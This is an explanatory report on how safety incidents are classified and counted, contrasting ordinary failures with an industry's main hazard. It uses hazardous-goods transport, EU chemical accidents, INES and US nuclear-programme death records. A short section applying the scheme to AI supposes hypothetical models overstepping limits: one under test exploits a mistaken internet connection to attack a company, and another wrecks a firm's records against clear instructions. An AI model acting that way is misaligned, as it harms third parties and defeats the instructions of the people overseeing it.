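# Ordinary Operational Failures and the Main Hazard: How Safety Incidents Are Classified, Counted and Weighted

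## What counts as an ordinary failure and what counts as the main hazard

Safety programmes in dangerous industries usually centre on one danger, the *main hazard*. This is radiation at a nuclear site, explosives at a munitions depot and chlorine gas at a chlorine works. For the companies that build the most capable AI systems, it is what those systems might do or help somebody to do. Many accidents at such places nevertheless come from *ordinary operational failures*, which could happen in many workplaces, such as a fall from a ladder, a vehicle crash, a skipped maintenance job or a wrong setting. Risk assessors have to decide how much attention each kind deserves, and they can start with incident records. But any count depends on how somebody classified the incidents, and even simple cases can be misclassified.

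In a hypothetical case, a tanker full of petrol collides with a car at a junction, and the impact kills the car's driver. A valve on the tank breaks and some petrol runs into the road, but it doesn't ignite. Does this count as a dangerous-goods death?

There is a decent case for yes. The lorry was carrying dangerous goods, some of them escaped, and a person died. But suppose the tank had held milk. The driver would have died just the same, from the same blow, so the property that makes petrol dangerous goods in the first place (it burns) played no part in the death. Official wording differs on exactly this point. US carriers must telephone the authorities within 12 hours when a person dies "as a direct result of a hazardous material", according to eCFR's *§ 171.15 Immediate notice of certain hazardous materials incidents*, part of the online code of federal regulations, whereas British officials,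 in the guidance page *Report a dangerous goods incident* (2024), class an incident as serious if someone dies "as a result of the incident". US officials have even answered a near twin of the question. A haulage firm asked them about a fatal crash in which the hazardous load stayed intact, and the reply, PHMSA's *Interpretation Response #03-0028* (2003), was that the firm owed no immediate notice. (PHMSA is the US regulator for the transport of hazardous materials.)

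### What started it, and what did the harm

The question "is this a dangerous-goods death?" conflates two others, what started the accident and what caused the harm. In the tanker case, a collision started the accident and its force caused the harm, so both answers are ordinary. If the petrol had instead caught fire and burned the driver to death, the accident would have started the same way, but the petrol would have caused the harm. An analyst who looks only at how accidents start would file both deaths as road crashes, while one who looks only at injuries would file the first under road traffic and the second under dangerous goods.

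Some record-keepers already separate the two. Eurostat's manual for the European Union's workplace accident figures, *European Statistics on Accidents at Work (ESAW)*, has one variable for the "deviation", the abnormal event that triggered the accident, and another for the "contact", how the victim got hurt. Each has its own "material agent", the object or tool involved, and the two agents may differ. One of the manual's examples is a bricklayer who feels faint, falls from scaffolding and is injured by the fall. Eurostat normally leaves out accidents with a purely medical cause, but it counts this one because the height of the scaffolding made the injury worse. The US hazardous-materials incident report, *Form 5800.1* (2019), makes a similar split when recording harm, with separate entries for deaths that the material caused or contributed to and deaths that did not result from it.

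Combining the answers to the two questions gives four kinds of accident. The table and the names in it were made for this reference and are not an official classification.

| | The main hazard did the harm | Something ordinary did the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **An ordinary failure started it** | *Escalation*: a tanker crashes, the petrol ignites, and the fire kills the car's driver. | *Ordinary throughout*: a tanker crashes, the impact kills the car's driver, and the spilt petrol does not burn. |
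| **The main hazard started it** | *Hazard throughout*: an unstable chemical, correctly packed and stored, decomposes and explodes, killing a worker. | *Side effect*: the same chemical explodes far from anyone, and a resident dies in a car crash during the evacuation. |

Nuclear planners have a term for part of the side-effects category. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary of safety terms defines "non-radiological consequences" as the psychological, social or economic damage that an emergency, or the response to it, does to people's lives and health (IAEA, 2022).

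Neither question always has a clear answer. Suppose the car's driver survives the impact, badly hurt, but firefighters hold back for twenty minutes because of the petrol on the road, and the driver bleeds to death. They would have gone straight in if the tank had held milk, so the petrol contributed to the death even though it touched nobody. But it is doubtful whether the death was a *direct* result of the petrol, so how the death is classified depends heavily on whether the record-keeper's criterion is "contributed" or "direct result".

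It is even harder to say what started an accident, because the chain of causes has no natural beginning. The chemical that decomposed on its own may have done so because a supplier got the stabiliser wrong, and that error may trace back to a purchasing manager who skipped a check. An investigator who keeps going will probably find an ordinary lapse behind most accidents. The bottom row of the table is then nearly empty, and "ordinary failures start nearly every accident" becomes true because of where the investigator stopped. Eurostat avoids this problem by having coders record the last deviation before the injury, though it concedes that the last link is not always the best one for prevention.

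### Terms for the events and for the counts

*Incident* is the broadest term. IAEA uses it for any unintended event or unauthorised act whose consequences, real or potential, are more than negligible for safety. This includes equipment failures, near misses and sabotage. From here on, *accident* means an unintended incident that did actual harm. IAEA also uses the word for events that could have had serious consequences but did not. *Report a dangerous goods accident or incident*, from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, distinguishes the two by severity. An accident involves fatal or serious injury or major damage, and an incident is less severe. Two records of "accidents" can therefore cover quite different events.

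A *near miss* is a sequence of real events that could have ended in significant harm but did not because of the conditions at the time. The hypothetical tanker crash is an accident because there was a collision, and also a near miss because there could have been a fire. A record that allows only one category per event will leave out one of these classifications.

The IAEA uses "safety" to mean protection from radiation risks unless it states otherwise, which excludes hazards unrelated to radiation. Under this usage, a welder's fatal fall at a reactor is not a safety matter, because the agency exists to deal with radiation and other bodies deal with falls. Anyone who treats a nuclear safety record as a list of everything that hurts people at nuclear sites will therefore undercount ordinary failures, possibly by a great deal.

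The *initiating event* is the first failure in the chain that leads to an accident, and the *agent of harm* is whatever physically or directly did the damage. These correspond to the two questions above. A *barrier* is any device, procedure or check that stops a failure from releasing the main hazard, such as the steel shell of a tank or a second signature on a work permit. (IAEA keeps the word for physical obstructions, so a signature would not qualify there.)

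An ordinary failure can contribute to an accident by disabling a barrier, without starting anything. The IAEA treats a component as failed once it can no longer do its job, whether or not anybody needs it at the time, and notes that a fault in a backup system may stay hidden until a test or a real demand. For example, a fitter might reassemble a relief valve wrongly in March, with no effect until September, when pressure rises for an unrelated reason and the valve stays shut. The fitter's error did not itself injure anyone and, on most people's reading, did not start the accident, but it left the valve unable to prevent it. If the fitter made the same mistake on the spare valve, that mistake disabled two barriers, which engineers call a *common cause failure*. The four-way table has no cell for failures that disable barriers, so an analyst who uses it should record failed barriers alongside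 it.

The remaining terms are used in counting. *Severity* is how bad an event was, measured in deaths, money or time. Eurostat uses the number of full calendar days the victim is unfit for work, with separate codes for permanent incapacity and death. *Exposure* is the amount of activity over which the incidents occurred, such as hours worked, miles driven or runs of a model. (In radiation protection, it means being irradiated.) *Frequency* is the number of events per unit of exposure. Eurostat uses the incidence rate, which is accidents divided by persons in employment, times 100,000. If one firm has 30 accidents among 20,000 workers and another has 10 among 2,000, the rates are 150 and 500, so by this measure the second firm is more than three times as dangerous to work for, despite having a third as many accidents.

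Even a rate can mislead when the mix of work differs. A country with many farmers, builders and drivers will have a higher accident rate than a country of office workers, even if each trade is equally safe in both. Eurostat corrects for this by giving each branch of the economy the same weight in every country. Comparing a tanker fleet with a refinery raises the same problem.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

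People who think that safety programmes neglect ordinary failures may mean that these failures are more numerous, that they kill more people, or that they deserve more weight. None of these claims follows from the one before it.

An invented record shows why. Say that an industry had 1,000 accidents in twenty years.

| Kind of accident | Accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary throughout | 960 | 40 |
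| Escalation | 35 | 70 |
| Hazard throughout | 5 | 10 |
| Side effect | 0 | 0 |

Accidents that were ordinary throughout account for 96% of the events but a third of the deaths. More numerous accidents don't necessarily kill more people, because the death toll also depends on severity, and here the rare events were much more severe.

The same table shows that "ordinary failures kill more people" is ambiguous. Ordinary failures *started* the accidents that led to 110 of the 120 deaths (92%), while the main hazard *did the harm* in 80 (67%). Campaigners for better vehicle maintenance and for better fire protection could each correctly claim a majority of the deaths, because both would count the 70 people who died in escalations. Much of the disagreement about ordinary failures may be of this kind, though only real figures can show how much.

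Even if ordinary failures have killed more people on any reading of the record, they do not necessarily deserve more weight, because a weight is a judgement about the future and the record covers a limited period of the past. For example, ordinary accidents at a plant might kill two people a year, while a large release that would kill 1,000 might have a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any year. The release would then account for five expected deaths a year, more than twice the ordinary toll. But the plant would have about a 90% chance (0.995 to the twentieth power) of going twenty years without a release, in which case its record would show around 40 ordinary deaths and none from the main hazard.

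Defenders of counting can fairly object that the 1 in 200 estimate isn't based on observed events, so whoever makes it can choose as high a number as they like. That is a reason to examine carefully how people estimate rare events, but it doesn't make a record with no such events evidence that the risk is small.

Weight also depends on what extra effort would achieve. An ordinary failure might deserve more attention because it takes little effort to fix, or because it starts escalations, even if it kills few people directly. So the claim about weight could be true even if the other two are false. Under the IAEA's graded approach, controls should be as strict as the likelihood and possible consequences of losing control warrant. That principle is compatible with all of this. It includes *possible* consequences as well as likely ones, and does not specify how to weigh one against the other.

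### The main hazard in AI

In this report, the main hazard for AI means serious harm caused either by a capable model acting outside its instructions or by people misusing a dangerous capability, for instance to build a weapon or break into a power grid. Ordinary failures are those that any computer service can have, such as outages, bugs and misconfigured systems.

The four kinds carry over reasonably well. If a clinic's booking system depends on a model and an outage makes patients miss treatment, the accident is ordinary throughout. If an engineer connects a test network to the internet by mistake and a model under test uses the connection to attack a real company, the accident is an escalation. If a model wrecks a firm's records against clear instructions, using access it was properly given, the accident is hazard throughout. If the developer shuts the model down in a hurry, any harm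 to customers from losing a service they relied on is a side effect.

A person who misuses a model does so deliberately, so the result is not an accident in the sense given above. It is still an incident, which is consistent with the IAEA's definition of a reportable event. That definition covers occurrences that the operator did not intend, including deliberate action by others.

The line between the main hazard and an ordinary bug is harder to draw. Petrol is a substance, so it is easy to tell apart from a steering fault. A model is software, so "the model acted outside its instructions" and "the software had a bug" can describe the same event. The milk test helps somewhat. Here it means imagining a conventional program in the model's place, with the same permissions and the same faulty settings, and asking whether the harm would still have happened. If a cleanup script would have deleted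 the same files, the failure was ordinary. If the harm required an ability to find the gap, work out what lay beyond it and continue, the main hazard was involved. Many cases will fall in between, especially where a vague instruction left it unclear what the model was supposed to do.

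## How incident records decide what caused an accident

Before counting incidents, record-keepers have to decide which events to include, what counts as one event, which part of the chain of causes determines its category, whether it can have several categories, and who settles doubtful cases. The rules for assigning incidents to categories are called *coding rules*. They can greatly raise or lower the apparent share of ordinary failures, and readers can't infer them from the totals alone.

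### The threshold for entry

American carriers must send a written report on almost any unintended release of hazardous material during transport. Under PHMSA's *Guide for Preparing Hazardous Materials Incidents Reports* (2004), they must also report some events in which nothing escaped, such as the discovery of an undeclared shipment or structural damage to a large cargo tank. Some small spills of less dangerous goods are exempt unless they happen during air transport.

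A rule like this fills the record with minor leaks. Of the 20,228 incidents in 2006, only 340 involved a vehicle crash or derailment, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's table *Hazardous Materials Transportation Incidents*. Most incidents came from human error or failed packages, particularly during loading and unloading. But the crashes and derailments, under 2% of the total, caused nearly 84% of the property damage. If the regulator had admitted only costly incidents, crashes would probably have been one of the largest categories. Someone choosing between driver training and warehouse training would therefore get a very different picture from each record, even though crashes and loading errors are both ordinary failures.

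The threshold for chemical sites in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, is much higher. National authorities notify the European Commission of major accidents at these sites, and their reports go into a database called eMARS. A *major accident* is an occurrence such as a major emission, fire or explosion that results from uncontrolled developments, leads to serious danger to people or the environment, and involves a dangerous substance. It must also meet at least one of several tests. Those set by the European Parliament and Council include:

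- a fire, explosion or discharge involving at least 5% of the quantity that puts a site in the directive's upper tier
- one death
- six people on the site, or one person outside it, in hospital for at least 24 hours
- an evacuation of more than two hours that adds up to at least 500 person-hours
- damage of at least €2 million on the site or €500,000 outside it.

The database excludes a fatal fall from a ladder at a chlorine works because the fall isn't a major accident, even though it meets the criterion of one death. Most deaths from ordinary failures are ineligible, so the database is nearly useless for comparing them with deaths from the main hazard. It can still help to show what started the large releases.

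A record with a high threshold, such as a death or a wrecked house, is probably more complete than a record of leaking drums, because severe events are hard to overlook, while the number of leaks recorded depends on how conscientious the warehouse staff are. But few events meet a high threshold, and the small failures that might have given warning go unrecorded. The EU partly makes up for this by asking authorities to also notify near misses of particular technical interest. These are useful for learning, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because they were chosen for their interest.

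Limits on scope exclude accidents from the record much as thresholds do. The EU directive leaves out military sites, radiation hazards and most transport between sites, so a chlorine tanker crash on a motorway doesn't belong in eMARS, even if the gas poisons people in a nearby village.

### What counts as one incident

Injury statistics usually count people, while records of hazardous events usually count events. Suppose an explosion kills 30 workers in the same year that 30 others die in separate falls. Falls then make up 30 of the 31 fatal accidents (97%) but half of the deaths. Counting events makes sense for measuring how often controls fail, and counting victims makes sense for measuring how much harm resulted. Where the main hazard kills people in groups, ordinary failures will look more important in event counts than in victim counts.

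The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reproduces the US Defense Department's list of these accidents. The department counted events, so a 1957 flight whose crew dropped two bombs into the Atlantic to lighten the aircraft has a single entry.

It isn't always obvious where one event stops and another begins. If a supplier fits forty drums with the same bad gasket, and they leak on forty different lorries, a regulator who collects a report for each shipment gets forty incidents, although arguably only one thing went wrong. Shipments that cross borders can produce duplicates too. To prevent this, IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) provides for only one country to post the report on each transport event. (INES is the scale that governments use to tell the public how serious a nuclear or radiation event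 was.)

### Which part of the chain to code

An incident record could classify a fatal petrol fire after a crash in at least three ways. The crash is the initiating event, the burning petrol is the agent of harm, and the missed brake inspection that led to the crash might be the root cause.

US carriers report incidents on Form 5800.1, which records different candidates for the cause in different boxes. It classifies deaths by agent of harm, and PHMSA's example of this rule is almost exactly the tanker case. Official totals of hazardous-materials deaths therefore include only those that the material caused, as FHWA notes. They leave out deaths in which the material played no part, but attribute every death from fire or fumes after a crash to the cargo.

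The form offers 38 codes for why a package failed, including "Human Error", "Inadequate Maintenance", "Forklift Accident" and "Vehicular Crash or Accident Damage". Only two, self-ignition and polymerisation, name a reaction of the cargo itself, though the cargo may also cause interior corrosion. A reader of these forms would therefore conclude from the boxes on deaths that dangerous goods kill people, but from the cause codes that accidents come from mistakes, wear and collisions.

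Even this fairly clear scheme leaves room for judgement. On the form, PHMSA asks whether the material "cause[d] or contribute[d] to" a death, but in the instructions it tells carriers to enter deaths that resulted "directly" from the material. The driver who bleeds to death while firefighters hold back would probably count under the first wording but not the second. Carriers must also put the "most probable or fundamental cause" of a package failure first, but the most probable cause may not be the fundamental one. Age most probably destroyed the gasket, but the fundamental cause may have been that nobody replaced it, and each cause has its own code.

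The US military's definition of a nuclear weapon accident depends on neither the initiating event nor the agent of harm. It depends on what happens to the weapon. In the version that the Center for Defense Information reproduces, an accident is an unexpected event involving nuclear weapons or their components that results in any of the following:

- an accidental or unauthorised launch, firing or use that could create a risk of war
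- a nuclear detonation
- a non-nuclear detonation or burning of a weapon or radioactive component
- radioactive contamination
- seizure, theft or loss of a weapon or radioactive component, including by jettisoning it
- a public hazard, "actual or implied".

The definition of a nuclear weapon accident doesn't mention deaths. If a crew jettisons a bomb over the ocean and lands safely, that counts as a nuclear weapon accident. If a lorry carrying a warhead runs over a pedestrian and the warhead is unharmed, that probably doesn't count, unless an official finds an implied public hazard.

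Researchers from the Defense and Energy departments applied this definition to old records in the winter of 1980–81. They removed a 1963 event, which an official chronology from 1968 had listed as a Titan missile burning in its silo, because they found that only a small retrorocket had fired, without damaging the missile or warhead. They also moved a 1966 case down one category, to "significant incident". In that case, a warhead had come away from a Terrier missile aboard a ship, fallen about eight feet and been dented. The definition suits an organisation whose first concern is losing control of a weapon, but it would be a poor measure of how many people die in work with nuclear weapons.

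INES also considers barriers. It has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one before. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", while events without safety significance are rated Level 0. Officials assess an event's impact on people and the environment, on the site's radiological barriers and controls, and on *defence in depth*, the set of safety provisions that back one another up. The highest of the three results becomes the rating. The IAEA rates Chernobyl at Level 7, Three Mile Island at Level 5 and an event with one radiation death at Level 4.

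Most events the scale is meant to rate are failures of equipment or procedures, and many hurt nobody. Those would all be rated Level 0 if actual harm were the only criterion, so the designers let weakened defences alone raise a rating as far as Level 3. Officials can add a level where, for instance, one fault disabled several protections or the safety culture was poor. As a result, the record can include a fitter's mistake in reassembling a relief valve even if the valve is never needed. But the rating measures how serious the event was for radiation safety, not whether an ordinary failure started it.

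Coding by root cause is arguably the most useful approach for prevention, because it identifies something a manager can fix. But it also depends most on where the investigator stops tracing causes, and it probably biases the count most towards ordinary failures.

### One code or several

If each accident gets a single cause code, the categories add up to 100% and nobody can count an accident twice. But when an accident has several causes, the coder has to choose one, and the statistics leave out the rest.

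Most of the larger schemes therefore allow several codes. On eMARS, reporters separate initiating events from "major occurrences" and can select any number of causative factors from groups labelled human, organisational, plant or equipment, external and other. The European Environment Agency (EEA), which runs the reporting platform, explains this in *Reporting of major accident information under the Seveso Directive (eMARS)*. Because reporters can select several factors, the categories can overlap. If, hypothetically, 60% of accidents had a human factor and 70% an organisational one, at least 30% would have both.

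Reporters also need a way to say that they don't know the cause. An earlier version of the form let them choose "not known / not applicable" or "not identified" as a cause. The EEA removed both options because they weren't in the legislation and testers said they caused confusion. A reporter can still choose "other", but then an analyst can't distinguish an unusual cause from an unknown one.

In US workplace statistics, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) handles overlap by coding each injury or death separately for its nature, the part of the body, the event, the source and any secondary source, the worker's activity and the location. The BLS's *Event or Exposure* (2012) defines "event" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as the manner in which the source produced the injury. So these statistics mainly describe how people got hurt, and a failed inspection three weeks earlier has no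 obvious place in them.

Forklifts were the source of 84 work-related deaths in the United States in 2024, according to the US National Safety Council (NSC). "Forklift" is a code for the source of an injury, and most forklift injuries are also coded under an event, such as a transportation incident or a contact incident. Anyone who adds the forklift deaths to the transportation deaths will therefore count some people twice.

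Coders choose among competing sources and events by following an order of precedence, which can change. In *Coding Selection Rules*, the CDC, the US public health agency, warns users that the rules for source and event changed significantly in the system's second version. The count in one category might therefore jump at that point even if nothing changed in workplaces. According to the BLS, the event code also governs the choice of source in the current version, so a mistake about the event can carry over into the source.

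### Who decides, and when the record closes

The people who know most about an accident often have the most to lose from an honest report. US carriers write their own reports, and a carrier might well prefer to report a "defective component", which implies that the shipper or manufacturer was at fault, rather than "inadequate training", which implies that the carrier was. An outside official has less reason to misstate the cause but knows less about what happened.

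A note to the US table *Hazardous Materials Fatalities, Injuries, Accidents, and Property Damage Data*, with figures up to 1999, explains that federal officials decided whether a death was related to the hazardous material after telephoning the carrier that sent the report. The call can reveal that a driver's death was recorded as caused by the material when the crash itself killed him, but the official may hear only the carrier's account. In the EU, a national authority files the report on a major accident, and in the INES system a designated national officer posts the rating. The operator therefore has less direct control over the final classification, although the authority and the officer presumably still rely heavily on what the operator tells them.

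How long the record stays open matters most for injuries that kill slowly. PHMSA's *Incident Reporting* describes the current US requirements as a telephone call within 12 hours for the more serious incidents, a written report within 30 days and, in certain circumstances, a follow-up within a year. The agency's older guide lists a death from injuries caused by the hazardous material as one of those circumstances. The count should therefore include a worker who dies of burns after four months, but probably not one who dies of lung damage after four years. In the EU, the authority has up to a year to send its first report and should update it when further analysis is available. INES officials can issue a provisional rating and replace it later.

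An early cut-off for counting deaths keeps the figures comparable and lets statisticians publish them, but it undercounts deaths from hazards that kill slowly. Falls and crashes mostly kill at once or within weeks. A cancer from radiation or a toxic chemical may take decades, and by then doctors usually can't tell which exposure caused it. Analysts can add *latent cancer fatalities*, the deaths they estimate will result from a given radiation dose. The total then combines observed and estimated deaths, and readers should be able to see how many there are of each.

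### One overturned forklift in four records

Suppose a forklift overturns at a civil nuclear site and crushes its driver. One of the forks punctures a drum of radioactive waste, slightly contaminating a few square metres of floor. Nobody receives a significant radiation dose. How this accident is recorded depends on whose rules apply.

In workplace-injury statistics, the accident counts as a death. The source is the forklift, and the event is probably a transportation incident. The drum most likely won't appear in the data because it didn't injure anybody.

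The death doesn't count under INES, because the IAEA excludes events that are solely a matter of industrial safety, such as a fall or an electric shock that kills a worker at a nuclear facility. If radiation had killed the driver, the accident would have been rated Level 4. Here, officials would rate only the punctured drum. They would probably choose Level 0 because there was so little contamination, or perhaps Level 1 if they found a weakness in the site's procedures. The rating is hard to predict more exactly, and the agency concedes that countries don't rate events consistently at this boundary. It asks them to share events internationally from Level 2 upwards, or when the public abroad takes an interest, so other countries might never hear of the accident.

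The carrier must file Form 5800.1 only if the drum was still in transport. If the carrier had already delivered it and left, transport had ended and no form is due, though PHMSA notes that a death may need reporting to OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. If the carrier was helping to unload, the accident happened during transport. The carrier would then report the spill, enter "Forklift Accident" as a cause of the package failure, and record one death that did *not* result from the hazardous material. In both cases, the official count of hazardous-materials deaths stays at zero.

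The EU database has no entry because the directive doesn't cover hazards from ionising radiation. If the waste had been a toxic chemical, there probably still wouldn't be an entry. There would have been a death, but a small puddle isn't a major emission or a serious danger.

| Record | Entry for the accident | The driver's death |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace-injury statistics | One fatal injury, source: forklift | Counted |
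| INES | Level 0, possibly Level 1 | Not considered |
| Form 5800.1, carrier still unloading | One spill, cause: forklift accident | Noted, but outside the hazardous-materials total |
| Form 5800.1, after delivery | None | None |
| EU major-accident database | None | None |

None of these officials made a mistake, but an analyst who judged the danger of nuclear work from INES alone would conclude that almost nothing happened that day. An analyst with only the injury statistics would not know that a drum of radioactive waste was involved. The IAEA warns against using INES ratings to compare the safety performance of sites or countries.

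### How far coders agree, and what nobody reports

The value of coding rules depends on how consistently people apply them. In one test of the US injury codes, coders matched the final choice at least 70% of the time for the type of event, the body part and the primary source of injury, even at the most detailed four-digit level. That is respectable for such fine distinctions, but up to three codes in ten could still differ.

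Researchers have also examined Europe's accident codes. Jacinto, Santos and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the coding reliability of work accidents statistical data*, tested how reliably Portuguese accident data were coded under the European scheme and recommended assessing coding quality across the EU. Molinero-Ruiz, Martin-Bustamante and colleagues (2015), in *How reliable and valid is the coding of the variables*, examined validity as well as reliability. Reliable coding can still be invalid, because two coders who misunderstand "deviation" in the same way can agree with each other.

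Small error rates distort the counts of rare categories most. In the invented industry with 1,000 accidents, 960 were ordinary throughout and 40 involved the main hazard. If coders classify 95% of each group correctly, they will move 2 of the 40 main-hazard accidents into the ordinary column and 48 ordinary accidents into the main-hazard column. The record will then show 86 main-hazard accidents, more than double the true number. The record might instead undercount the main hazard, for instance if a busy coder files anything with a vehicle in it as a crash. Before relying on the rare category's total, it is worth rereading its original reports and checking a sample of the common category for cases that belong in the rare one.

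Some accidents never reach a coder. EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, estimates their number by comparing official accident figures with what workers report in interviews. *Updated estimates of the phenomenon of under-reporting of accidents at work* (2024) makes this comparison for accidents that led to more than three days off work. EUROGIP's earlier analysis, *Estimating the level of under-reporting of accidents at work in Europe* (2017), found that under-reporting mainly affected agriculture and older workers, with no significant problem among the young and no significant difference between men and women. The finding about agriculture is plausible because many people on farms work for themselves or for relatives, and there may be nobody whose job is to file a report.

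The effort of reporting probably contributes to under-reporting too. PHMSA estimates that Form 5800.1 takes 96 minutes to complete, which is a long time to spend on a small leak. Employers may also worry about blame or insurance costs, and workers about their jobs. These pressures affect the reporting of minor injuries and small leaks more than that of deaths, which are difficult to hide. Under-reporting will therefore tend to make ordinary failures look rarer than they are in a count of accidents, but it should distort a count of deaths much less.

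Secrecy can hide accidents involving the main hazard too. The Defense Department's normal policy was to neither confirm nor deny that nuclear weapons were at any particular place, and in the early years the armed services had different reporting requirements. The department thought it "possible but not likely" that its list had missed an early accident. The Center for Defense Information called the published reports incomplete and vague, and said the accident reporting system did not cover all significant mishaps. Part of that disagreement is about what counts as an accident. The Navy had further categories, code-named Bent Spear and Dull Sword, for weapon incidents that fell short of an accident, so such an incident could be missing from the list even if it had been properly reported.

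## Deaths and accidents in nuclear work and with nuclear weapons

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the country's bomb factories, nuclear laboratories and experimental reactors for almost three decades after the Second World War. Unlike most of the record-keepers described so far, it counted ordinary deaths and deaths from the main hazard together. Its *Operational accidents and radiation exposure experience* covers staff and contractors from 1943, when the Manhattan Engineer District was in charge, to 1975.

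| | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 184 | 57% |
| Operations, such as production and research | 121 | 38% |
| Government functions | 16 | 5% |
| **All deaths** | **321** | **100%** |
| Of these, from nuclear causes | 6 | 1.9% |

Nuclear accidents caused six of the 321 deaths, three from blast and flying objects and three from whole-body radiation. The other 315 deaths were from ordinary accidents, more than 50 for every nuclear death.

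Radiation accounted for an even smaller share of injuries than of deaths. There were 19,225 lost-time injuries, meaning injuries that kept somebody off work, but only 41 workers (about 0.2%) were involved in lost-time radiation accidents. Twenty-six of them showed clinical signs of radiation injury. Three had a permanent partial disability and four lost a finger or toe. The other 15 never showed any signs, and presumably missed work so that doctors could monitor them.

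The commission reported 2.75 injuries per million hours worked, which implies about 7 billion hours in all. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, the death rate was roughly 9 per 100,000 workers a year, of which nuclear causes accounted for less than 0.2.

*A Summary of Accidents and Incidents Involving Radiation in Atomic Energy Activities*, by Hayes, an official in the commission's safety branch, gives the causes of the programme's 184 deaths up to 1955. Falls killed 43 people, electrocutions 31, cranes, bulldozers and other mobile equipment 25, motor vehicles 20 and miscellaneous accidents 63. Radiation killed two. Hayes estimated that the programme would have had twice as many deaths at the rate reported by the National Safety Council's industrial members, who generally had better records than industry as a whole. So ordinary accidents caused most of the deaths even though the commission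 was fairly good at preventing them by the standards of the time.

Radiation caused only 2% of deaths, but this figure doesn't measure how dangerous radiation is, because radiation and ordinary hazards faced very different levels of control. Hayes explained that many people saw a period of trial and error as a necessary evil in controlling ordinary injuries. Managers rejected that approach for radiation from the start, because its effects could appear much later. A manager who cut radiation controls because of the 2% figure might therefore remove the reason it was so low. But this argument could justify any amount of spending on any hazard that hasn't killed anyone recently, so it needs evidence of what happened when the controls were weaker.

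### The six nuclear deaths

The early history of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first bombs, provides a little of that evidence. All six nuclear deaths came from *criticality accidents*, in which nuclear material has an unintended chain reaction, or one much stronger than intended. In 1945 an employee was stacking heavy blocks around nuclear material at night, alone except for a guard, when he dropped the last block onto the pile. He died 24 days later. The laboratory then introduced rules on who could do such work and how they had to plan it. In 1946 a scientist was demonstrating a similar experiment by hand when his screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later.

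After the second death, managers stopped these experiments until engineers had built remote controls. Mistakes still happened, and in 1952 two crew members made the same algebraic error and added too much material to an assembly, which went out of control. They saw a puff of smoke on a television screen, and nobody was hurt. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents* (1971) lists 26 runaway reactions up to 1970. Nine of the unplanned ones took place behind heavy shielding and three at sites far from staff. The remaining deaths happened where people still worked beside the material. In 1958 a chemical operator at Los Alamos died after starting a stirrer in a tank that held about ten times as much plutonium as anyone thought. In 1961 three men died while reassembling machinery on top of SL-1, a small experimental reactor in Idaho.

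In the SL-1 accident, one or more of the three crew members pulled a control rod much further out than the maintenance procedure allowed. The reactor's power surged and it exploded. Two of the men died at once, and the third died of a head injury within two hours.

The commission filed these three deaths under nuclear causes. Health Physics News' *The REAC/TS Radiation Accident Registry* (2012), which describes an accident registry kept at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, classes them as "nonradiation" deaths because a steam explosion did the physical damage. Both choices are defensible, since a nuclear reaction drove the explosion but a boiler can kill people in the same way. Under the registry's rule, the main hazard's share of the 321 deaths falls from 1.9% to 0.9%. Classifying the deaths by initiating event could reduce it to zero, because the initiating events (a dropped block, a slipped screwdriver,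 a badly tracked tank and a maintenance error) were all ordinary failures.

The registry lists 30 US deaths from radiological or nuclear incidents between 1944 and mid-2012, 21 of them attributed to medical diagnosis or treatment. Ten patients in Ohio died because somebody used the wrong graph paper when calculating the strength of a radiation source, and two in Texas died because of a software error. The registry's staff conclude that human error was the root cause of every case. That's probably true in some sense, but it doesn't help anyone choose between precautions, because it puts every case in the same category.

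### Cancers that appeared later

All these figures cover only accidents. They exclude a worker who breathed in plutonium in 1950 and died of lung cancer in 1980. They also exclude the miners who dug the uranium, most of whom worked for private companies that sold their ore to the commission.

The miners were by far the worst affected. Radon, a radioactive gas, collects in badly ventilated uranium mines. US government researchers followed more than 3,000 white miners from the Colorado Plateau for several decades, and by 1990 about 370 of them had died of lung cancer, nearly six times the expected number. The roughly 300 extra deaths in this one group almost equal the 315 ordinary deaths in the commission's entire record. Many of the men smoked, which accounts for some of the excess, but the risk rose with radon exposure, and researchers also found high rates of lung cancer among Navajo miners,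 few of whom smoked heavily.

The effect is much smaller, relative to their numbers, among workers at nuclear plants and laboratories. The largest study, INWORKS, covers about 310,000 workers from France, Britain and the United States. Richardson and colleagues reported in 2023 that deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and lymph) rose by about 52% per gray of accumulated dose. A gray is a unit of absorbed radiation, and several grays received at once are usually fatal. Most of these workers received far less over a whole career. If the average was around a fiftieth of a gray, radiation raised their solid-cancer deaths by about 1%, or somewhat under 300 of the roughly 28,000 in the study. These are latent cancer fatalities, so nobody can identify which of the deaths radiation caused.

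About a third of the workers in the study were American, so a very rough guess is 100 delayed deaths at US sites. Adding these to the six lowers the ratio of ordinary to nuclear deaths from 50 to 1 to about 3 to 1. If we also add the miners, radiation killed more people than ordinary accidents, although a fair comparison would then have to include miners killed by rock falls and vehicles. The periods and workforces don't match well enough for a proper ratio. The claim that ordinary accidents killed vastly more people than radiation still seems true of accidents at the commission's sites, but not of nuclear weapons production as a whole.

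Compensation claims are a poor measure of how many cancers radiation has caused among nuclear weapons workers. Congress set up a compensation programme for these workers in 2000. For many cancers, its officials estimate the probability that radiation was the cause, and they pay if the upper end of a 99% confidence range is 50% or more. This rule deliberately favours the claimant. For some groups of workers whose doses can't be reconstructed, the law presumes that radiation caused certain cancers. This may well be fair to people whose employer kept bad records, but it means that successful claims will outnumber the cancers that radiation caused.

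### The 32 weapon accidents

Unlike in nuclear work, the main hazard with nuclear weapons, an accidental nuclear explosion, has never happened. The Pentagon's list of accidents from 1950 to 1980 has 32 entries, selected under the definition given earlier, which depends on what happened to the weapon. Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps* reproduces the entries for a military medical course, and they break down as follows.

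| What the accident involved | Entries |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | 27 |
| Missiles | 3 |
| A store of weapon components | 1 |
| Classified, in the Atlantic | 1 |

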